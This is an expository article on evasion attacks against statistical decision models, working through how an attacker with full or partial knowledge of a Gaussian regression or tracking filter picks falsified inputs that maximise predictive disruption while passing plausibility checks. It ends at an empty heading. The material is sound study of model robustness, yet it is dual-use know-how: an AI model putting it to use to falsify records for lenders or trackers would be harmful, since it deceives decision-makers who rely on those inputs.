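# Manipulating the inputs of statistical decision models: what an attacker gains from knowing the model

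## The model, the attacker and what each of them knows

Many everyday decisions rely on a statistical model that uses observed figures to produce a probability distribution over something not yet observed. A lender may fit such a model to past loans, then price a new loan by using the applicant's income, debts and credit history to predict a distribution over the interest rate. Someone who can alter those figures before they reach the model can shift the rate without changing the model itself. Adversarial machine learning is the study of this and other deliberate tampering with the data that learning systems depend on.

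Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Disruption of Conditional Inference on Multivariate Gaussians*, worked through the lending case with data from Lending Club, an American loan platform. Their model was an ordinary linear regression on seven figures about each applicant. For one applicant, the most probable interest rate was 12.7%. An attacker who knew the model exactly, and who would change no figure by more than a tenth, lowered that to 12.1%. A second attacker, who had only a probability distribution over the model's parameters, lowered it to 12.5%. Both attackers aimed to shift the distribution of the rate away from its correct position, in whichever direction worked, while keeping the figures believable; they weren't trying to get a cheaper loan. A difference of 0.6 percentage points is small on one loan, but it adds up over years and over many loans. The second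 attacker moved the rate less even though Caballero and colleagues had centred that attacker's beliefs on the true parameters, which made them correct on average.

The decision-maker is the person or system that acts on the model's output, here the lender. The true evidence, z′, is the set of input values actually observed, and the corrupted evidence, z, is what the attacker replaces it with. The predictive distribution is the model's probability distribution for the unknown quantity, Y, given the inputs. In the lender's regression, it is a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of the applicant's figures and whose variance is the same for every applicant. The decision-maker believes that z is the true evidence.

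### Changing the inputs or changing the model

The lender has already fitted its model before the attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls attacks that modify the inputs of a deployed model evasion, and attacks at the training stage, where the attacker controls some of the training data or even the parameters, poisoning. Fitting a Bayesian model produces a probability distribution over the parameters, and poisoning distorts that distribution. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) moved the estimated effect of credit on business profits from −4.71 to 6.28 with 20 deletions and duplications in the 16,560 records of a Mexican microcredit trial. A poisoned model misprices every later applicant, whereas evasion affects only the prediction at hand.

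"Evasion" is a slightly awkward name for what happens to the lender, because it better suits attackers trying to get past spam filters and fraud detectors. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, point out that research has concentrated on classification, probably because a regression has no decision boundary whose crossing would count as success. A change in the rate from 12.7% to 12.1%, for example, crosses no such boundary. Defining the best attack on a regression therefore requires a way to measure how much damage a change of inputs does.

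### What the attacker may not know

A white-box attacker knows the model and its parameters exactly. NIST's definition also includes knowledge of the training data, but for a regression with fixed coefficients this makes no difference to an evasion attack, because anyone with the coefficients and the variance can compute every prediction without the past loans used to fit the model. A black-box attacker has no inside knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs.

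Grey-box covers everything in between, and studies differ in what the attacker doesn't know. The attacker may not know the parameters, for instance. In the loan example, the second attacker knows that the lender uses a linear regression, but not the coefficients, the noise variance, or the averages and correlations of applicants' figures. Caballero and colleagues give the attacker more knowledge in another example, where the decision-maker tracks a moving object from sensor readings. That attacker knows how position follows from velocity and is unsure only of the starting values and how noisy each step is.

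Other attackers lack the training data, the architecture (such as the arrangement of layers in a neural network) or some of the features (the model's input variables). Arce and colleagues tested all three gaps on a model that predicts wine quality from 11 chemical measurements. One attacker had a third of the training records, and another had the wrong network architecture. Two more knew only seven of the measurements, either the most informative seven or the least. Lacking training data is a serious gap when the model is Bayesian, because the data and the prior together determine the fitted distribution over the parameters.

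An attacker who doesn't know part of the model can guess it and attack the guessed model as if it were the real one. Or they can assign probabilities to the possibilities and choose the attack that does best on average. Caballero and colleagues use this second, Bayesian approach for unknown parameters. Arce and colleagues describe a version for unknown architectures, in which the attacker lists candidate models, weights each by how credible it seems, and attacks the weighted average of their predictions. In their wine experiments, however, they use the simpler first approach. The attacker computes an attack on a substitute model, and the experimenters then try that attack on the real one.

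Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) argue in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that attackers almost never have perfect knowledge, except perhaps insiders, and that the grey-box case is the most common in security. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, because they need only the interface that every customer uses. The two views fit different targets. Anyone can send thousands of queries to a cloud service, whereas a loan applicant gets a few tries at most but may well guess what sort of model the lender uses.

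Both accounts are consistent with NIST's reason for studying the white-box attacker, which is that it represents a worst case. That is probably right, but real attackers don't always use optimisation. NIST reports an examination of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. About 100 were adversarial, and their makers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images. This evidence comes from only one detector.

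### From common knowledge to probabilities

NIST traces the first known evasion attacks to 1988, but the subject took its present shape in 2004 with *Adversarial Classification*, by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues. They objected that nearly all data mining treats the source of the data as independent of the data miner, while spammers and fraudsters adapt to whatever is deployed against them. They modeled the problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary. As Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial classification*, a full equilibrium was too hard to compute, so the players took turns. The classifier was first optimized for clean data, the adversary then found the best attack on it, the classifier adjusted to that attack, and so on. Each player had to know all the parameters of the other, an assumption game theorists call common knowledge. Dalvi and colleagues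 conceded that it was a very strong one. A year later Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the attacker's perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked instead how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to defeat it.

The next wave of research again assumed that the attacker had perfect knowledge of the model. According to NIST, Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues found in 2013 that an attacker could use a model's gradients (the rates at which its output responds to each input) to calculate which small changes to the inputs would make its output wrong. Szegedy and colleagues named the results adversarial examples, and in 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the computation to a single gradient step.

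Rios Insua and colleagues used this kind of attack on a simple neural network that recognised 99% of handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell to 62%, although the altered digits were still perfectly readable to a person. The attacker needed to know the network's architecture and all its weights. In the same paper, they attacked a spam filter by adding to each spam message one word that is common in legitimate mail, and the share of spam that got through rose from 19% to 50% on average. This second attack requires far less knowledge of the model, so an attacker can sometimes do damage without having the weights.

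Decision analysts dealt with the common-knowledge assumption more directly through adversarial risk analysis, a method that dates from 2009. It describes the problem from one participant's point of view and uses probability distributions for whatever that participant does not know about the opponent. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) illustrate it in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* with a sealed-bid auction for a rare book. A bidder, Daphne, values the book at v and believes that a bid of x wins with probability F(x), so she picks the x that maximizes (v − x)F(x). Suppose she values it at $175 and thinks her rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $100 and $200. Her best bid is then $137.50. She can find it without solving her rival's problem or knowing what the rival believes about her, though she can use any views she has on how the rival thinks to build a better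 F.

Most work in this tradition advises a defender who is unsure about the attacker. Caballero and colleagues apply the method to a grey-box attacker, who puts probabilities on the decision-maker's model. Banks and colleagues use the term concept uncertainty for not knowing how an opponent reasons, whether by game theory or by rule of thumb. The attacker's problem is easier in this respect, because the lender puts the figures into the model and uses the output without reasoning about the attacker. The attacker is therefore unsure only about the model's parameters.

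### A two-variable example

The probability is easiest to see with one unknown, Y, and one input, Z. Each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. Y could be the interest rate and Z the applicant's debt ratio, both rescaled. The true input is z′ = 1, one standard deviation above the average.

Together Y and Z form a multivariate Gaussian, the extension of the bell curve to several variables. A vector of means and a covariance matrix describe it completely. The matrix, Σ, has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere, so with ρ = 0.8 its rows are (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Once Z is known to equal z, the distribution of Y is again normal:

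Y given z has mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ².

With ρ = 0.8 and the true input z′ = 1, the mean is 0.8 and the variance 0.36, which is a standard deviation of 0.6. If the attacker submits 2 in place of 1, the mean moves to 1.6 and the standard deviation stays at 0.6. The same holds with any number of variables, where the formulas are

mean of Y given z = μ_Y + Σ_YZ Σ_ZZ⁻¹ (z − μ_Z)

variance of Y given z = Σ_YY − Σ_YZ Σ_ZZ⁻¹ Σ_ZY.

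The subscripts mark the parts of the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix that belong to Y, to Z or to both. The input z appears only in the first line, so in a Gaussian model with fixed parameters, false inputs can change the prediction but not how certain it looks.

The inverse of the covariance matrix appears as often as the matrix itself. In the example its rows are roughly (2.78, −2.22) and (−2.22, 2.78), and 1/2.78 gives 0.36, the variance of Y once Z is known. The inverse also measures how unusual a set of values is when the variables are correlated. If income and credit limit have the same correlation of 0.8, an applicant one standard deviation above average on both has a squared distance from the mean of 1.1 by this measure. An applicant one standard deviation above average on income and one below on credit limit has a squared distance of 10. Neither of the second applicant's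 values is unusual by itself, but the combination is, so a bank would have reason to check that application again.

Suppose the attacker does not know ρ and thinks 0.7 and 0.9 equally likely. This belief, held before seeing any data, is the prior distribution. The attacker then obtains one genuine record in which Y and Z both equal 1. The model assigns this record a density of about 0.124 if ρ is 0.7 and about 0.216 if ρ is 0.9. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching density and rescales the results to give the updated belief, called the posterior distribution. The probability that ρ is 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 0.216/(0.124 + 0.216), or about 0.64.

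A decision-maker can be Bayesian too, and then there are two sets of beliefs to keep apart: the decision-maker's, about how Y depends on Z, and the attacker's, about the decision-maker's model. A Bayesian decision-maker does not settle on one value for each parameter. The predictive distribution averages over the posterior, and so contains uncertainty of two kinds. Say Y equals βz plus noise of variance 1, the decision-maker's prior for β is standard normal, and the training data are n records whose squared inputs average 1. The predictive variance at input z is then

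1 + z²/(n + 1).

The 1 is noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which no amount of data removes. The other term is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen only n records. With 10 records the variance is 1.09 at z = 1 and 1.82 at z = 3, so an attacker who moves the input far enough out can make the prediction much less certain. With 1,000 records it is 1.009 even at z = 3, so the attacker can hardly change it. Arce and colleagues met this problem in a regression on two independent predictors. They judged that an attack on the spread was unlikely to work with 1,000 records, so they generated a dataset of 10 to study one. The attack then moved most inputs away from the training data, to where the predictive variance is larger.

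The last tool is a measure of damage for regression, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from P. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as Q gives less probability to the outcomes P produces. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Swapping the coins gives 0.37, so the order generally matters. It doesn't matter for two normal distributions with the same variance, where the divergence is half the squared difference between the means, measured in standard deviations. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.5, and a difference of two gives 2. Caballero and colleagues define disruption as the divergence between the predictive distribution under the true evidence and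 the one under the corrupted evidence.

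## How far changed inputs move a Gaussian prediction

When the unknowns and the inputs are jointly Gaussian, disruption has a short exact formula. Caballero and colleagues (*European Journal of Operational Research*, 2025) derive a version of it and use it to construct their attacks.

The matrix B = Σ_YZ Σ_ZZ⁻¹ contains the regression coefficients. Each entry is the change in the predicted mean of one unknown when one input rises by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed. S is the covariance matrix of the unknowns given the inputs, so the prediction from inputs z has mean μ_Y + B(z − μ_Z) and covariance S.

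### Only the mean moves

Suppose the true evidence leads to a normal prediction with mean m′ and covariance S′, and the corrupted evidence to one with mean m and covariance S, both over k unknowns. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the first to the second is

½ [ (m − m′)ᵀ S⁻¹ (m − m′) + trace(S⁻¹S′) − k + ln(det S / det S′) ].

The first term measures how far apart the means are, and the others compare the spreads. Since the inputs don't affect the covariance, S′ = S. The trace then equals k and the logarithm is zero, which leaves

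disruption = ½ (m − m′)ᵀ S⁻¹ (m − m′).

Swapping m and m′ doesn't change the divergence, so it is symmetric for any number of unknowns, as it was for one. The divergence is half the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations apart m and m′ are, accounting for correlations.

Caballero and colleagues point out that other statistical distances could replace the divergence. When two normal distributions share a covariance matrix, common alternatives such as the total variation and Hellinger distances also depend only on the Mahalanobis distance and grow with it. An attacker who cared only about disruption would therefore rank possible attacks in the same order under any of these measures. The choice matters once the attacker weighs disruption against the risk of detection.

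### The disruption matrix

The two means differ by m − m′ = B(z − z′), because μ_Y and μ_Z cancel. Substituting this gives

disruption = ½ (z − z′)ᵀ Q (z − z′), where Q = Bᵀ S⁻¹ B.

Q is the disruption matrix (it has nothing to do with the distribution Q in the definition of the divergence). Caballero and colleagues arrive at a longer expression, their Property 1:

disruption = ½ (zᵀQz + vᵀz + c).

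They write its ingredients in terms of the inverse covariance matrix Λ = Σ⁻¹ and the vector η = Λμ:

Q = Λ_YZᵀ Λ_YY⁻¹ Λ_YZ

v = 2 (Λ_YZᵀ m′ − Λ_YZᵀ Λ_YY⁻¹ η_Y)

c = m′ᵀ Λ_YY m′ − 2 η_Yᵀ m′ + η_Yᵀ Λ_YY⁻¹ η_Y.

In this form v and c seem to bring in further facts about the model, including its means. They don't, as the following simplification shows. It is a derivation made here from the paper's definitions. In the same notation, the mean under the true evidence is m′ = Λ_YY⁻¹(η_Y − Λ_YZ z′). Putting that into v gives

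v = 2 Λ_YZᵀ Λ_YY⁻¹ (η_Y − Λ_YZ z′) − 2 Λ_YZᵀ Λ_YY⁻¹ η_Y = −2Qz′.

The constant c is a complete square:

c = (m′ − Λ_YY⁻¹η_Y)ᵀ Λ_YY (m′ − Λ_YY⁻¹η_Y).

The bracket equals −Λ_YY⁻¹Λ_YZ z′, so c = z′ᵀQz′. The three terms of Property 1 then add up to

zᵀQz − 2z′ᵀQz + z′ᵀQz′ = (z − z′)ᵀ Q (z − z′).

The two definitions of Q also agree, since Λ_YY = S⁻¹ and Λ_YZ = −S⁻¹B.

An attacker who only wants to disrupt the prediction needs to know just B and S. The short form doesn't include the averages of the inputs or the unknowns, and it depends on the change z − z′, not on the starting point. Adding $5,000 to an applicant's income therefore disrupts the lender's prediction equally whether the applicant is rich or poor.

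### Disruption in standard deviations

With a single unknown, a shift of d standard deviations gives a disruption of d²/2, so d is the square root of twice the disruption. The white-box attack on the loan had a disruption of 0.007, or a shift of 0.12 standard deviations. The attack moved the rate by 0.6 percentage points, so one standard deviation of the lender's prediction is about 5 points. This shift is small compared with the errors the regression makes on honest applications.

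We can also interpret d by how often the outcome lands inside the decision-maker's 95% interval. If the model is right when its inputs are true, the outcome lands inside the interval 83% of the time after a shift of one standard deviation (disruption 0.5), and only 48% of the time after a shift of two (disruption 2).

In the two-variable example, B is ρ and S is 1 − ρ², so Q = ρ²/(1 − ρ²). The table gives the effect of submitting 2 when the true input is 1.

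| Correlation ρ | Q | Shift of the mean | Standard deviation of the prediction | Shift in standard deviations | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.577 | 0.167 |
| 0.8 | 1.778 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.333 | 0.889 |

Between ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, the shift of the mean grows by 60%, but the disruption grows more than fivefold because the prediction also becomes tighter. Q, the ratio of the variance that the input explains to the variance it leaves unexplained, is about 49 at ρ = 0.99. A false input therefore disrupts an accurate model more than it disrupts a vague one, though much of the difference comes from measuring the shift relative to the prediction's standard deviation. From ρ = 0.8 to ρ = 0.99, the shift of the mean grows from 0.8 to 0.99, while the standard deviation shrinks from 0.6 to 0.14.

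With several unknowns, the square root of twice the disruption is the largest shift, in standard deviations, of any weighted combination of them. No single unknown can have moved further than that, but each may have moved much less. For example, if two house prices normally rise and fall together, a large disruption may come from a change in the gap between them, even though each price has moved only modestly.

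### Linear regression

A linear regression predicts Y as normal with mean β₀ + βᵀz and variance σ². Here B = βᵀ and S = σ², so

Q = ββᵀ/σ² and disruption = (βᵀ(z − z′))² / (2σ²).

Caballero and colleagues fit the lender's regression into their framework by assuming that applicants' figures are jointly Gaussian. They then build the joint distribution with Σ_YZ = βᵀΣ_ZZ and Σ_YY = σ² + βᵀΣ_ZZ β. Computing B and S from these blocks gives βᵀ and σ², because Σ_ZZ cancels. Incomes and debts are rarely normally distributed, but the disruption formula still holds because it relies only on the regression. The Gaussian assumption matters for judging how plausible the false figures look.

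A regression has two inputs, a debt ratio with coefficient 0.6 and an income with coefficient −0.3, and its noise variance is 0.36. The rows of Q are then (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.25). Raising the debt ratio by one unit gives a disruption of 0.5, and lowering income by one unit gives 0.125. Doing both gives 1.125, more than the sum of 0.625, because both changes push the mean the same way and the formula squares the total shift. Raising the debt ratio by one unit and income by two gives zero, because the two shifts in the mean cancel.

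Changes of that last kind do not affect disruption, so an attacker can use them freely to make the false figures look more ordinary. There are also many of them. The rank of Q, the number of independent directions in which a change has any effect, cannot exceed the number of unknowns. The lender's regression has seven inputs and one unknown, so six independent directions do not affect the rate. In another of their examples, Caballero and colleagues predict house prices in four Arizona counties from prices in eleven others, so at least seven directions have no effect.

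Changing a single input does not move the prediction if its column in B is zero. Caballero and colleagues suggest that an input's value does not affect the divergence if it has no association with the unknowns or with the other inputs. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. A figure may be strongly correlated with the interest rate and still have a coefficient of zero once the other figures are in the regression, in which case falsifying it alone has no effect.

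These results depend on the decision-maker treating the coefficients as known. In a Bayesian regression like the one that Arce and colleagues attack, the inputs also change the spread of the prediction, so the terms that cancelled above no longer cancel. In the earlier example with 10 training records, suppose the best estimate of the coefficient is zero. Moving the input from 1 to 3 then changes only the variance. The divergence is 0.055 in one order and 0.078 in the other, so it is no longer symmetric. An attacker can still do some damage by changing an input whose estimated coefficient is zero.

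### Tracking a moving object

A linear state-space model describes a hidden state that changes step by step and noisy readings of that state. In Caballero and colleagues' version, an object moves across a plane at roughly constant velocity. The hidden state is the object's two coordinates and two velocities, and a sensor reports the coordinates at each of 11 moments. Every variable is normal, with a mean that is a weighted sum of variables earlier in the chain. Together the variables therefore form one large Gaussian over 44 unknowns and 22 readings, and the formula for Q applies unchanged.

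Unlike in regression, the attacker cannot alter the readings without moving some part of the inferred path or speed. This follows from the equivalent expression Q = Λ_ZZ − Σ_ZZ⁻¹, where Λ_ZZ is the inverse covariance of the readings given the true path, and Σ_ZZ⁻¹ is their inverse covariance when the path is unknown. Given the path, the readings vary only because of sensor noise. When the path is unknown, its variation adds to their variance in every direction. Q is therefore positive in every direction and has its full rank of 22.

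In the white-box version of the example, the starting position has variance 0.01 and the sensor noise has variance 0.04. From the first reading of one coordinate alone, B = 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 and S = 0.008, so Q = 5. An error of one unit in that reading moves the estimated position by 0.2. The estimate's standard deviation is 0.09, so the shift is 2.2 standard deviations and the disruption is 2.5.

Many tracking systems use the Kalman filter to process readings as they arrive. The filter multiplies the gap between the actual and expected reading by a fixed matrix, the gain, and adds the result to the predicted state. When an attacker changes only the latest reading, the gain takes the place of B. The filter's covariance, like S, does not depend on the reading's value.

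### No upper limit

Disruption grows with the square of the change, so doubling every change quadruples the disruption. In the two-variable example with ρ = 0.8, submitting 101 in place of 1 gives a disruption of about 8,900. A Gaussian model does not discount implausible inputs, so each additional unit of change shifts the predicted mean by the same amount.

Statisticians who study faulty data have reached the same result without assuming an attacker. In *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024) measure the damage from one bad reading by the divergence between the filter's posterior distributions with and without it. They prove that this divergence has no upper bound for the standard Kalman filter. They take the two distributions in the opposite order to Caballero and colleagues, which makes no difference when the covariance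 is fixed.

A false reading can also distort predictions of quantities it doesn't measure. *Outlier-Robust Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (Rooijakkers, Rønneberg and colleagues, 2025) considers models that fit several related curves at once, treating all their values as jointly Gaussian. In these models, one corrupted observation on one curve can distort a correlated curve without limit. The only protection within the standard model is to set the covariance between the curves to zero, which gives up the benefit of fitting them together.

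They also examine real measurements of how two lines of cancer cells respond to the drug navitoclax, where one measurement was far too high for unknown reasons. The standard model's estimate of the dose that leaves half the cells alive was roughly one and a half times as high as the estimates from three outlier-resistant models, and its uncertainty was wider. If the parameters had been fixed, the value of an observation could not have widened the fitted curve's uncertainty, so the outlier probably also affected how the parameters were fitted. The direction of an accidental error like this one is arbitrary, but an attacker can choose the direction in which Q is largest.

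### What "indiscriminate" leaves out

Caballero and colleagues call their attacks indiscriminate, and in their formula a change and its exact opposite produce the same disruption. Raising the loan rate by 0.6 points scores the same as lowering it by 0.6, although the direction matters a great deal to a borrower. Caballero and colleagues recommend the approach for attackers who want broad disruption. An attacker who wants a particular result needs a target, and Arce and colleagues let the attacker choose one, such as a given expected profit.

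Disruption also does not account for what the decision-maker stands to lose. It measures error relative to the model's standard deviation, so a $10,000 error scores four times as much in a county where the model predicts house prices to within $5,000 as in one where it predicts them to within $10,000. If the predictions are used to set property taxes, the error may cost more in the second county, which could have far more houses. Similarly, a shift that turns an approved loan into a refused one scores no higher than an equal shift that leaves the decision unchanged.

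The formula doesn't use the actual value of Y either. Disruption compares two predictions from the same model, and the one based on true evidence may be wrong. If the right rate for the applicant had been 12%, the attack that moved the lender's estimate from 12.7% to 12.1% would have made it more accurate, and the disruption would still have been 0.007.

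## What the attacker may change and what still looks plausible

Disruption in a Gaussian model has no upper limit, so Caballero and colleagues limit the attacker's changes in two ways. The first is a feasible region, the set of corrupted inputs that the attacker is able or willing to submit, which usually depends on distance from the true record. The second is plausibility, which depends on distance from the average record. A change can easily satisfy one limit and fail the other.

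### How far each input may move

The simplest feasible region is a box, in which each input may move by a fixed amount in either direction. In the house-price example the amount is $15,000 per county, which is 10% of the price in Coconino County but 28% of the price in Greenlee, the cheapest. A percentage limit, as in the loan example, removes that unevenness but allows almost no change to a figure near zero. In the tracking example, a 10% limit lets the attacker move the first reading of one coordinate, 0.1, by only 0.01, but the last, 19.9, by almost 2. Measuring the same path from a different origin would change both allowances.

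Sensor tolerance has a clearer rationale. Caballero and colleagues suppose that a sensor has a resolution of one metre, so an error of up to a metre would probably not raise suspicion. An attacker who stays within one metre of the true reading can therefore ignore plausibility and cause as much disruption as possible. If the limit is two metres, the attacker has to consider plausibility as well.

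A ball requires a measure of distance, and the choice affects which inputs the attacker changes. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, the L2 norm is straight-line distance, and the L∞ norm is the largest single change. An L∞ ball is therefore a box with equal sides. In a linear regression with coefficients β, the most disruptive attack within radius ε has a simple form under each norm:

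- Under L1, the attacker spends the whole budget on the input with the largest coefficient, which shifts the mean by ε max|βᵢ|.
- Under L2, the attacker changes each input in proportion to its coefficient, which shifts the mean by ε√(Σβᵢ²).
- Under L∞, the attacker changes every input that has a non-zero coefficient by the full ε, which shifts the mean by ε Σ|βᵢ|.

The table applies this to the earlier regression, with coefficients of 0.6 for the debt ratio and −0.3 for income, a noise variance of 0.36 and a radius of 1.

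| Norm | Change in debt ratio | Change in income | Shift of the mean | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 0.894 | −0.447 | 0.671 | 0.625 |
| L∞ | 1 | −1 | 0.9 | 1.125 |

Attacks under L∞ cause more disruption partly because the L∞ limit is looser. It is a box that contains both of the other balls, and with 11 inputs its corners are 3.3 times as far from the true record as the surface of the L2 ball.

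*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in experiments with five white-box attacks on four kinds of classifier and 11 datasets. Where all the inputs were numerical, the three attacks with an L∞ limit changed about 80–100% of them. The two attacks that minimise L2 distance changed fewer. DeepFool typically changed 17–80% of the inputs, and the Carlini–Wagner attack usually changed 50–74%, but only 5–28% on a dataset with 50 inputs. Some low counts mean that the attack failed. On two datasets, for example, the Carlini–Wagner attack on a logistic regression changed no inputs.

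In the house-price example, the white-box attacker changed all 11 prices, eight of them by the full $15,000 allowed. The attacker changed the other three by less because a larger change would have lost more in plausibility than it gained in disruption.

### Plausibility as distance from the average

Caballero and colleagues measure plausibility by comparing the density of the corrupted inputs with the density at the most probable input, which for a Gaussian is the mean:

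ln( f(z) / f(μ_Z) ) = −½ (z − μ_Z)ᵀ P (z − μ_Z), where P = Σ_ZZ⁻¹.

P is the plausibility matrix. The quadratic form is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean, D², so the log ratio is −D²/2, which is zero at the mean and negative everywhere else.

The log ratio has no natural scale, but a standard statistical test provides one. If the model is right, the D² of genuine records follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are inputs. The average D² is then the number of inputs, and the table gives the value that 5% of genuine records exceed.

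| Example | Inputs | Average D² | 5% threshold for D² | Log ratio at the threshold | Density compared with the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One debt ratio | 1 | 1 | 3.8 | −1.9 | 1 in 7 |
| Income and credit limit | 2 | 2 | 6.0 | −3.0 | 1 in 20 |
| Loan | 7 | 7 | 14.1 | −7.0 | 1 in 1,100 |
| House prices | 11 | 11 | 19.7 | −9.8 | 1 in 18,700 |
| Tracking | 22 | 22 | 33.9 | −17.0 | 1 in 23 million |

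With 11 house prices, a record can pass even if its density is 18,700 times lower than the peak. A log ratio of −8 is far beyond the threshold for two inputs but higher than average for 22.

A lender that used the 5% threshold would stop one honest applicant in 20, so it might well choose a threshold that stops fewer. At the 0.1% level, the threshold for 11 inputs is 31.3, which lets the attacker change the inputs more without being stopped.

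The log ratio also rewards moving a record all the way to the mean, though hardly any genuine records lie near it. With 11 inputs, only 5% of genuine records have a D² below 4.6. A decision-maker who also checked for records that are too close to the mean could catch an attacker who relied too heavily on the log ratio.

### Small changes that stand out and large ones that don't

Suppose again that income and credit limit have a correlation of 0.8, and measure both in standard deviations from the average. The applicant's true record is at (1, 1), where D² is 1.1. Raising income by 0.8 and lowering the credit limit by 0.8 moves the record to (1.8, 0.2), where D² is 7.5, so it fails the test. Lowering both by 2.5 moves it to (−1.5, −1.5), where D² is 2.5, so it passes even though each figure has changed about three times as much. Lowering both by 1 moves it to the mean, where D² is 0, so the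 false record looks more plausible than the true one.

Which of these changes helps the attacker depends on the regression coefficients. If both coefficients are −0.3, lowering the two figures together raises the predicted rate, while moving them apart by equal amounts has no effect. If one is 0.3 and the other −0.3, changing both figures by the same amount has no effect. The attacker then has to move them apart, which makes the record less plausible because the figures are correlated.

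The true record may itself be implausible. In the house-price example, the decision-maker fits the model to monthly prices from May 2016 to February 2023, but the record under attack dates from January 2000. Arizona houses were much cheaper then, so the true prices almost certainly lie far from the model's mean, and a chi-squared test would probably reject them too. An attacker may be able to increase both disruption and plausibility here.

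### A penalty or a limit

Caballero and colleagues penalise implausibility by having the attacker maximise a weighted sum of disruption and the log ratio. The alternative, a hard limit such as D² ≤ 19.7, suits an automatic filter with a known threshold, since the attacker then gains nothing by being more plausible than the filter requires. A penalty better suits a human reviewer whose suspicion grows gradually, or an attacker who doesn't know the threshold. However, a penalty doesn't guarantee that the attack will pass a filter, because if the attacker puts enough weight on disruption, the best feasible attack may lie beyond any threshold a filter would use.

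Caballero and colleagues mention two simpler designs. An attacker could drop the penalty and stay within a small neighbourhood of the true record, but could then no longer fine-tune the balance. Alternatively, the penalty could be the divergence between the prediction from z and the prediction from average inputs. This simplifies the analysis but leaves out the associations among the inputs. With two coefficients of −0.3, an applicant at (1, −1) has an average predicted rate and so would incur no penalty, although D² is 10.

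### Categories, fixed fields and sums

Norm balls come from research on images, where every input is a pixel intensity on the same scale. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on tabular data, meaning records with named fields. It describes three kinds of constraint that such records must satisfy but a norm does not express.

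Some fields have only certain valid values. Models often store a category, such as the state where an applicant lives, as a row of zeros with a single one. In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) point out that switching categories then always produces the same large L2 distance. That distance is √2, more than moving an income scaled from 0 to 1 across its full range. A small limit on L2 distance therefore rules out every switch between states, yet it allows impossible records, such as an applicant who lives 0.9 in one state and 0.1 in another. Without a tight limit, the values can be far less plausible. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an unconstrained attack designed for images produced values of up to 247,739 in the state field. A constrained version kept the records valid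 and took little extra time.

Other fields, such as date of birth or blood group, are immutable, so attacks usually exclude them. Finally, some fields depend on one another. If total debt is the sum of mortgage and card debt, raising only the total by 1% is a tiny change under any norm, but the total no longer matches its parts.

According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, 38 of the 53 studies enforced valid types and ranges, 33 kept fixed fields unchanged and 28 preserved links between fields. Only 13 did all three. Only 11 studies considered whether the altered record looked realistic, while 34 included a norm in the attack's objective.

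Papers still differed in 2026 on which changes an attacker could make. If a change breaks the arithmetic of a loan record, *FraudBench* (2026) classes the result as an invalid record rather than a realistic attack. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which tested attacks on network-intrusion data, let the attacker change every field, but acknowledges that its largest perturbation budget, half a standardised unit, may be unrealistic for some fields.

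### Learning the rules from data

Writing every rule by hand takes expertise in each field. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules automatically with a technique from database research. Each rule, called a denial constraint, is a combination of conditions that should not occur together. In a bank's marketing data, for example, a client the bank had never contacted before cannot have a recorded result from an earlier campaign. The method tolerates a few exceptions, so that one faulty record doesn't eliminate a useful rule.

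The attack on a neural network then has two further steps. The first changes the inputs to alter the classification, moving each numerical field by at most a thirtieth of its range and keeping categories valid. An optional extension repeatedly freezes the least useful field and reruns the attack until few fields change. In the second step, a logic solver adjusts the record until it satisfies the rules. The limit on the size of each change represents the effort each field takes, and the limit on the number of changed fields represents how many different fields the attacker must deal with. Successful attacks that satisfied the rules changed 15–30% of the fields on average.

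On the bank data, a set of 5,000 of these rules accepted 88.3% of genuine records and caught 75.1% of records that the researchers had deliberately made inconsistent. An earlier method produced 51,000 rules that accepted 99.1% of genuine records but caught only 7.9% of the inconsistent ones. A set of 3.5 million denial constraints caught every inconsistent record but accepted only 14.4% of the genuine ones. Setting a chi-squared threshold involves the same trade-off between accepting genuine records and catching inconsistent ones.

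Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried their attacks on 11 real phishing pages by editing the web address and code. They succeeded with up to about 55% of the pages without changing how the pages looked. The mined rules worked no better than simply changing as few fields as possible, because they missed subtle links, such as those between different proportions of hyperlinks. Eleven pages is a small sample, but the result suggests that limiting the number of changes contributes much to keeping a record consistent. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses the method for its tests on tabular data.

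### Attacks that follow the distribution of the data

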